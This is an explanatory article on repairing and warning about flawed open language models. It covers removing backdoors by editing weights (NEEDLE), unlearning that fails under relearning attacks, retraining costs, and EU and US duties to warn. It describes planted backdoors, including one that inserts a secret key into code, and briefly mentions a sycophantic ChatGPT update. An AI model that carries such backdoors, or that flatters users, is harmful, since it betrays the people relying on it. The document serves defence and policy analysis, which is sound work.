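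A poor transfer can still be a useful starting point for training. The model that had fallen to 17.3% reached 78.7% after further fine-tuning. Newer methods are meant for models that differ more. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) moves fine-tuning between models of different widths and depths, and *Cross-LoRA* (2025) does something similar for adapters. However, another published method of this kind performed poorly when Chen and colleagues tried it on a new generation of Microsoft's Phi models. When such transfers succeed is still an open question, according to *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026).

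Subtracting the old base from the fine-tune should remove most of an inherited backdoor, because both models contain it. The exception is a backdoor that fine-tuning strengthened, as it did the most durable type in Cui and colleagues' experiments. Lin and colleagues measured abilities, not flaws, so the company would have to test the new model for the backdoor itself.

### Editing out a backdoor

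If there is no corrected base, the company can try to remove the backdoor from the weights it has. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, do this without training, provided they know the trigger. They run the model on the same prompts with and without the trigger and record the average internal activity each time. The difference gives a direction b, scaled to length 1, that represents the backdoor. The simplest edit then removes that direction from what each layer can write:

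W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

After the edit, bᵀW′ = 0, so the layer's output has no component along b. But b overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests, and in one test the simple edit raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. The full method, NEEDLE, protects four refusal directions and corrects the remaining errors layer by layer, which cut the increase to about 6 points.

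The researchers planted six backdoors in each of two models with about 4 billion parameters and measured how often the trigger still worked:

| Repair | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on clean answers to prompts with the trigger | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% |

NEEDLE lowered scores on ordinary ability tests by less than 1% on average. It completely removed the backdoors that inserted a secret key into code, but a backdoor that made Qwen refuse harmless requests still worked 15.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues planted these backdoors by fine-tuning, so the method may work less well on backdoors from pretraining. Even so, it looks like the best option for a company that knows the trigger and can't wait for a new base model.

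### Does unlearning last?

Unlearning methods are meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. A developer could use them on a model that has learned private or dangerous information, but the information often comes back when someone trains the model further.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearned material stays removed after further training. Their model initially answered 57.6% of a set of questions about cyberattacks correctly. RMU, an established unlearning method, cut that to 28.7%, close to guessing. The researchers then trained the model on part of the removed material and tested it on the rest. Its score rose to 54.6%, recovering about 90% of the loss. With the best of their own variants, the score rose only from 25.9% to 31.6%.

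The proposed explanation for the difference is that older methods mostly alter the few directions in which a model's internal activity varies most, and further training quickly undoes those changes. The new variant concentrates on minor directions, where changes are harder to undo.

Even harmless training can bring back the removed information. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 training steps on Wikipedia text restored hazardous biology knowledge in models treated with two established unlearning methods. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which ten unrelated examples were enough to restore most of the removed information. However, in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a newer method remained effective after further harmless training in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

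A good score after unlearning can also mislead. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models seemed to resist relearning only because their general abilities had collapsed. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), models that passed the questions used during unlearning still revealed the knowledge when asked reworded versions. The company should test with reworded questions, check ordinary performance, and repeat both tests after any later training.

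It also makes sense to unlearn last, after all fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* gives a cheap way to do this for a model that someone has already fine-tuned:

repaired fine-tune = fine-tune + (unlearned base − old base)

This is the same sum as in the transfer method, in a different order. The laboratory could publish the part in brackets as a patch for every fine-tune of its model. In the experiments, the patch still reduced hazardous knowledge in models that had been fine-tuned on the removed material. It wouldn't stop a user who wanted to restore the knowledge, but a developer who responds to a warning presumably doesn't want to.

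Unlearning looks less promising for UniText. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) cites earlier work in which leading unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of poisoned data.

### The cost of retraining

Retraining is the most dependable repair, but a small company can redo only its own stage of the training. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is 6 × parameters × tokens. Suppose an A100, a common data-centre chip, performs 125 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training a 7-billion-parameter base model on 2 trillion tokens would then take about 187,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $370,000. Fine-tuning it on 240,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 11 chip-hours and cost $22. Lin and colleagues used that number of examples per language, counting repeats.

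Computing is therefore a small part of the cost of a new fine-tune. The company also needs the training conversations, which the stranger may never have published or may have had to delete for privacy reasons. It then has to test the new model as carefully as the first one.

Suppose the laboratory has released a corrected base that is close to the old one, and the company can get the conversations. One person does all the work, at $100 an hour and eight hours a day, and retraining takes four runs to get right. The hours are invented but plausible:

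| | Transfer the difference | Fine-tune again |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, cleaning and checking the data | None | 60 hours, $6,000 |
| Technical work | 8 hours, $800 | 24 hours, $2,400 |
| Computing | $10 | $90 |
| Testing, including people reading answers | 40 hours, $4,000 | 40 hours, $4,000 |
| Total cost | $4,810 | $12,490 |
| Delay | 6 working days | 16 working days |

If the chatbot normally saves the company $400 a working day and has to stay off in the meantime, the delay adds $2,400 to the cost of the first option and $6,400 to the cost of the second. A filter that makes it safe to leave the chatbot running could be worth more than any saving on computing.

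If the transfer fails, the company pays for both the transfer and the fine-tuning. Trying the transfer first is worthwhile, before counting the cost of delay, if its chance of success is above $4,810 ÷ $12,490, or 39%. If one day of testing can reveal a bad transfer, the threshold drops to about 17%. The company should therefore try the transfer first if the new base is closely related to the old one, and go straight to fine-tuning if the laboratory trained the new base from scratch.

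Some flaws need less work than this, or none. When the problem is deleted data, Struckman's comparison of embeddings may show that retraining is unnecessary. A developer with an old LAION list can clean it by comparison before training again. If no repair passes the tests, or the law forbids using the model, the company can withdraw the chatbot and have its staff answer customers.

### Hosted models and downloaded copies

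The company has all this work because it runs a downloaded model. If it had rented one, the provider could have replaced the model for every customer at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. Users did not have to read a warning or install anything to get the old version back. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by the next day, with paying users due to follow within hours.

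*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do, such as monitor use, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. It points out that a developer can do none of these things to a copy someone has downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that developers of open-weight models can't guarantee that users will adopt an update.

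Central replacement has a drawback too, because it changes a model's behaviour for customers who had no problem with the old one. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, studied upgrades between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol by asking every model the same 900 questions, 50 times each. Upgrades that raised the overall score by up to 7.3 percentage points still made the model reliably worse on up to 8.3% of questions. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how unannounced updates can make a model refuse requests it used to accept, or produce output that a customer's software can't read. It recommends that customers run their own tests and block any update that fails them. This works only if the provider keeps the old version available for a while.

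Providers usually give notice when they retire a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster change, and emails customers who are actively using the model. But many customers don't act in time. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined 3,933 code changes on GitHub that appeared to replace retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimated that developers made 82% of the replacements after the old model shut down.

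That figure probably overstates how many applications broke. Kim's search terms included an error message that appears when a model is missing, which skewed the results towards late repairs, and about 45% of the genuine late changes were planned ones that mentioned no breakage. The differences between notice periods are more informative. Developers were late in 89% of cases for Anthropic's models, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, but in only 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. A provider that finds a dangerous flaw can't wait a year, so an urgent replacement will probably break some applications.

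Some of them will fail without anyone noticing. Kim found one application that hid the error and identified every dog as a golden retriever.

Customers who have fine-tuned a hosted model have the most work to do. In Kim's data, replacing a retired model added a median of 693 lines of code to applications with a fine-tuned model, compared with six to those that only sent prompts, although the first group had just 62 cases. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with their base model, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform. If a base model were found to be flawed after that date, OpenAI could withdraw it from everyone immediately, but customers couldn't use the platform to fine-tune a corrected version.

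## Who is obliged to warn whom?

OpenAI has promised to tell its customers before it retires a model. The company that runs SupportBot has no such promise. It downloaded Helpdesk-7B from a stranger, probably under an open licence that offers the files "as is", and has no contract with the laboratory or the university. If any of the three owes the company a warning, that duty has to come from legislation.

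Two European laws come closest. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them, and the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, regulates the security of software and connected devices. Legislators amended the AI Act this year, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. These are the duties that matter most for warnings:

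| Provision | Who must tell whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | General-purpose model providers make documentation available to businesses that build on the model | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Providers of high-risk systems inform distributors and deployers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
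| AI Act, Article 25 | Suppliers agree in writing what to tell the provider of a high-risk system | Probably the same dates as Article 20 |
| CRA, Article 14 | Manufacturers inform authorities and users of exploited flaws | 11 September 2026 |
| CRA, Article 13 | Manufacturers inform the maintainer of a flawed component | 11 December 2027 |

Only Article 20 of the AI Act and Article 14 of the CRA clearly require warning downstream users about a flaw found after release. Both mainly bind companies with a finished product, which are at the opposite end of the supply chain from the university.

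### The dataset publisher

Neither law requires the university to warn anyone about the poison in UniText. The AI Act has rules for suppliers of components, but exempts people who share them under a free licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Act's Recital 89 only encourages these people to publish documentation such as model cards and data sheets. The CRA covers software and hardware, so it does not apply to a collection of web text.

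Personal data is an exception. Under Article 19 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that erases someone's data at their request must tell every recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the organisation had made the data public, Article 17 also requires it to take reasonable steps to inform others who are using it. This duty to warn is more direct than any the AI Act imposes on dataset publishers, but it covers erasure and correction, not poisoned data or wrong labels. It is also weaker for publishers that keep poor records, because a publisher with no list of recipients can argue that telling them is impossible.

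### The laboratory and the fine-tuner

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a laboratory that offers a general-purpose model must normally document it, keep the documentation up to date, and make it available to businesses that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must give those businesses a good understanding of the model's limitations. A known backdoor is surely a limitation, so a laboratory that learned of one would have a hard time justifying unchanged documentation. But the article doesn't require the laboratory to tell anyone that the documentation has changed. The minimum contents in the European Commission's *Annex XII* include the type and provenance of the training data, but no notice of flaws found later.

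Most open models are exempt even from this. If Lab-7B has an open licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public, the laboratory doesn't need to write the documentation, unless the model belongs to the small group that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. The laboratory still has to publish a summary of its training data, which might name UniText and so help someone trace the poison.

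Lab-7B might not even count as a general-purpose model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission used a rule of thumb under which a model that generates text counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations. By the estimate used earlier for retraining costs, Lab-7B needed

6 × 7 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens = 8.4 × 10²² operations

which is just below the line. With 2.4 trillion tokens it would be just above.

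According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who fine-tune a model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. The 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. The stranger who made Helpdesk-7B is far below that, since fine-tuning on 120 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.006% of Lab-7B's total. So in a typical family of open models, hardly anyone between the dataset and the finished product has a legal duty to document the model for others, let alone to warn them.

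### High-risk systems

A chatbot that answers questions about deliveries is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. But suppose the company also sells HireBot, a version that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, once the company has reason to think HireBot doesn't comply with the Act, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the employers who use it. High-risk systems must meet cybersecurity requirements that cover poisoned training data, so an inherited backdoor would probably trigger these duties.

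The duty has not started yet. *Article 20*, in the unofficial edition of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The first date was originally 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Systems already on the market in December 2027 have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030. If the company launches HireBot for private employers in November 2027 and doesn't substantially modify it later, Article 20 might never apply to it.

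Article 20 also doesn't help the company find out about the flaw. The European Commission's *Article 25* is meant to fill that gap. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs to comply, and the July amendment added AI models to the list of what suppliers might provide. Article 25 doesn't mention flaws found later, but the provider's duties include correcting the system after release, so an agreement that doesn't cover such flaws would arguably be incomplete. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may recommend template terms for these contracts, which could give suppliers a fixed number of days to report a flaw.

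Such agreements will be hard to arrange for downloaded models. The exemption for free components doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the publisher of an open model would apparently need a written agreement with every maker of a high-risk system built on it, including makers it has never heard of. The think-tank report *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (CERRE, 2026) notes that real value chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines. A licence with a notification clause might meet the requirement, but Article 25 doesn't settle whether it would.

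Under another rule in Article 25, when someone else turns a provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the new provider about the system's "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider can avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms of use clearly specifying that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one.

Providers report serious incidents to officials instead of downstream users. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report them to national authorities or the AI Office. Providers of systemic-risk models have a similar duty under Article 55, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the high-risk duty, but that duty will probably apply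 to little until the high-risk rules themselves begin. A regulator that receives reports about several products might notice that they share a base model, but someone would still have to warn the makers of other products built on it.

### Exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) already requires manufacturers to warn users when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirms in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* that reporting became mandatory on 11 September 2026.

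Suppose the company also offers SupportBot as a phone app, and attackers start using the backdoor to extract customers' records. If the company becomes reasonably certain of this at 9 a.m. on a Monday, it has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to send an early warning to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

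The company must also inform the affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them how to protect themselves. If it fails to do so in time, the national team may inform them instead. Fines for breaking the reporting rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

A flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger the reporting deadline, however serious it is. If a researcher finds the planted documents before an attacker uses them, the company can legally say nothing for now. This rule is badly suited to backdoors, because the best time to warn people is before the attack. The CRA also requires companies to report severe incidents, including those capable of introducing malicious code into a product. Poisoned data that makes an agent run an attacker's commands might qualify, but the provision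 doesn't mention models.

The reporting duty applies to products that were on the market before the CRA, and Addleshaw Goddard adds that it continues after a manufacturer has stopped supporting them. It also covers exploited flaws that came from someone else's component, so the company would still have to report one that came from the laboratory's model.

From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also tell whoever maintains it, fix the problem in its own product and share any fix it has developed for the component. The company would then have to tell the stranger about the backdoor. The other companies that use Helpdesk-7B might not hear about it, because the stranger, as an unpaid individual, has no duty to tell them. They might find it in the European vulnerability database, to which ENISA adds reported flaws once a fix or workaround exists and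 the manufacturer agrees.

Foundations and companies that support free software over the long term count as "open-source software stewards" and have lighter duties. A steward needs a security policy that encourages people to share information about vulnerabilities. It must report exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities to the extent that it takes part in development, but it has to inform users only about severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for that development. If a foundation published Lab-7B, it would have a stronger duty to report an exploited backdoor to the authorities than to tell the model's users.

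The SBOM requirement also starts in December 2027. The law firm CMS expects, in its briefing *AI in every product*, that manufacturers will in practice need to list models too. The CRA requires the SBOM to cover at least a product's top-level dependencies, which for SupportBot would mean Helpdesk-7B but not Lab-7B or UniText. Regulators can ask for the SBOM, but manufacturers don't have to give it to customers. The SBOM should help the company answer a warning about Helpdesk-7B, but for a warning about UniText, the company would need the fuller records that voluntary AI-BOM guidance recommends.

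Regulators can also ask a company who supplied it with a product and, where the information is available, whom it supplied in turn. Companies must be able to provide this information for ten years. An authority could use it to trace a chain of sales, but the stranger who gave away Helpdesk-7B has no record of who downloaded it.

### When a model counts as part of a product

Whether the CRA applies depends on how people get the software, so the same model can fall inside or outside it. The Commission published guidance on this in July, which Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises. The guidance isn't binding, and the answers below apply its general rules to the invented case:

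| How people use the model | Does the CRA apply? |
|---|---|
| Customers chat with SupportBot on the company's website | Usually not, because the software runs remotely |
| A commercial phone app relies on a SupportBot server built by or for the company | Yes, to the app and the server functions it needs |
| A commercial phone app relies on a model rented from another provider | Yes to the app, but probably not to the rented service |
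| Customers install a commercial program that includes the weights | Yes |
| The stranger gives away Helpdesk-7B | No |
| A laboratory sells Lab-7B as a download | Probably, though the CRA defines software as computer code and weights are numbers |

A company is the manufacturer of its app whether it rents the underlying model or uses an open one. In that sense, CMS is right that the choice has little effect on the company's legal position. But the CRA does not cover cloud services that someone else designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so the provider of a rented model may have no CRA duty to the app's users.

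CMS also calls fine-tuning a strong sign of a "substantial modification", which makes the person who carries it out a manufacturer. This could matter for a business that fine-tunes a commercial product and sells the result, but it doesn't affect the stranger, who sells nothing.

Companies can also be sued. Under a separate EU directive on defective products, a manufacturer can be liable for damage caused by missing security updates, even if it wasn't at fault. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A company that knows about a backdoor and says nothing would find it hard to defend itself.

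### The United States

No federal statute imposes a general duty to warn people who have built on a flawed model or dataset. Industry rules, such as those on medical device recalls, can apply to a finished product. State laws on advanced AI have focused on reporting to government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office.

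Colorado's 2024 AI law came closer to requiring a downstream warning. As first passed, it required developers of high-risk systems to tell the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused, or was likely to have caused, algorithmic discrimination. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to June 2026, and pressure to rewrite it continued, so the clause is more useful as a model for drafting than as a protection to rely on. Because it covers only "known" deployers, it would also excuse a publisher that had never kept a list of them.

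Courts in many states recognise a duty to warn customers after a sale. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), an influential summary of the case law, gives four conditions for this duty: the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk; it can identify the people at risk and assume they don't know about it; it can reach them with a warning they can act on; and the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. A company that sells a model to registered customers could easily meet all four. A hobbyist who gives a model away probably isn't a seller. Courts are also still working out when software counts as a product.

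### Two datasets with binding updates

Contracts can impose duties that legislation leaves out, and the terms of two datasets already do this for cases where people withdraw their data. One is The Stack, a collection of more than six terabytes of source code for training models. BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, compiled it from public repositories with permissive licences, and programmers can ask to have their code removed. Before downloading the dataset from Hugging Face, users must agree to update their copy to the newest version that BigCode designates as usable. BigCode promises to email them when that version changes. Anyone who shares the dataset must impose the same terms on the recipient.

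This solves several problems that held up the repair of LAION-5B. BigCode has a list of recipients and a way to reach them, and the recipients agreed in advance to act. The main weakness is enforcement, because BigCode can refuse someone access to later versions but can't see whether an old copy is still on their server. The terms also cover only copies of the dataset, so they don't oblige anyone to retrain a model that learned from code its author later withdrew.

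UK Biobank has much more control over its users. It holds health and genetic data on about half a million British volunteers, and researchers get access only for an approved project, after their institution has signed an agreement. Participants can withdraw permission for any further use of their data at any time. When they do, UK Biobank sends each affected project a list of their identification numbers. Each project has its own set of numbers, so the researchers can match the list directly against their files. They must leave those people out of future analyses but don't have to redo finished ones.

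A research group that ignored the list would risk its institution's access to data that few medical researchers could easily replace. UK Biobank has also moved most new work onto its own cloud platform, which should make withdrawals easier to enforce because fewer researchers hold separate copies.

Neither organisation appears to have published a compliance rate. Papers that use UK Biobank often mention excluding participants who had withdrawn, which suggests that researchers receive the messages and know what to do. But these statements are self-reported and can't replace an audit, since a paper can't show whether an old file is still on a laptop. For The Stack, a rough check would be to see which version publishers list as training data for new models, though many leave the data out of their model cards.

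The same terms would work for poisoned data or wrong labels. A dataset publisher could require registration, email every holder when a version becomes unsafe and oblige them to stop using it for new training. People would then no longer be able to download the data anonymously, and some would look for a copy elsewhere.

### Should volunteers have to warn people?

The case for obliging publishers to warn users is that they are often the first to hear about a flaw and can easily publish a notice. If 100 companies each repeated the 60-hour search that Wang and colleagues made for medical models, they would spend 6,000 hours on something a publisher might have explained in an afternoon. Goodwill may also not be enough, since operators in the earlier experiments did little about servers that mainly endangered other people. Because so many models are derived from a few base models, a duty on the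 publishers of those base models would cover many models without affecting most hobbyists.

The argument against a legal duty to warn is that volunteers can stop publishing. Someone who uploads a fine-tune for free gains little from it, and the risk of a fine could easily outweigh that gain. Others would delete a model at the first sign of trouble, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and leave its users with an error message. A duty that starts when a publisher learns of a flaw could also discourage people from testing their own models. The Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for open-source software, writes in *EU AI Act and CRA* that it has spent two years working with European policymakers to keep the two laws from inadvertently harming open source.

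Legislators accepted much of this argument. Individuals who publish software for free are outside the CRA, and a link for donations doesn't change that, according to Orrick. The CRA also provides that reporting a flaw doesn't by itself increase the reporter's liability. Neither side has measured how many volunteers a modest duty would have driven away, so any estimate is a guess. A duty to put a notice on the model's own page would probably deter very few, but a duty to find every derived model and contact its developer would deter many more, and most volunteers couldn't fulfil it anyway.

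Hubs could take on some of the burden. A publisher or scanner would report a flaw once, and the hub would warn the owners of declared descendants. Under the CRA, merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't make a hub a distributor, so hubs currently have no duty to pass on warnings. A law that created this duty would have to specify whose reports a hub must forward, or rivals could use false reports to damage each other's models. It would also need to cover more than one hub, since publishers who disliked a warning system could move their models elsewhere, as users did after Civitai's ban.

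The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places most of the burden on commercial users. A company that builds free components into its product has to check them, deal with their flaws for a support period of normally at least five years, and report flaws and send fixes to the maintainers. The European Commission may also set up voluntary programmes in which companies pay for security checks of the free software they use. This arrangement is fair in that the people who earn money from a model pay to keep it safe, and it leaves volunteers free to publish.

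A duty on commercial users works only if the company knows about the flaw. The CRA gives manufacturers a strong reason to look for warnings, but there may be none to find if the volunteer stays silent and the hub forwards nothing. It therefore works best to give publishers a small duty too, such as marking a model's page when they learn of a serious flaw, and to have the hub forward warnings automatically.
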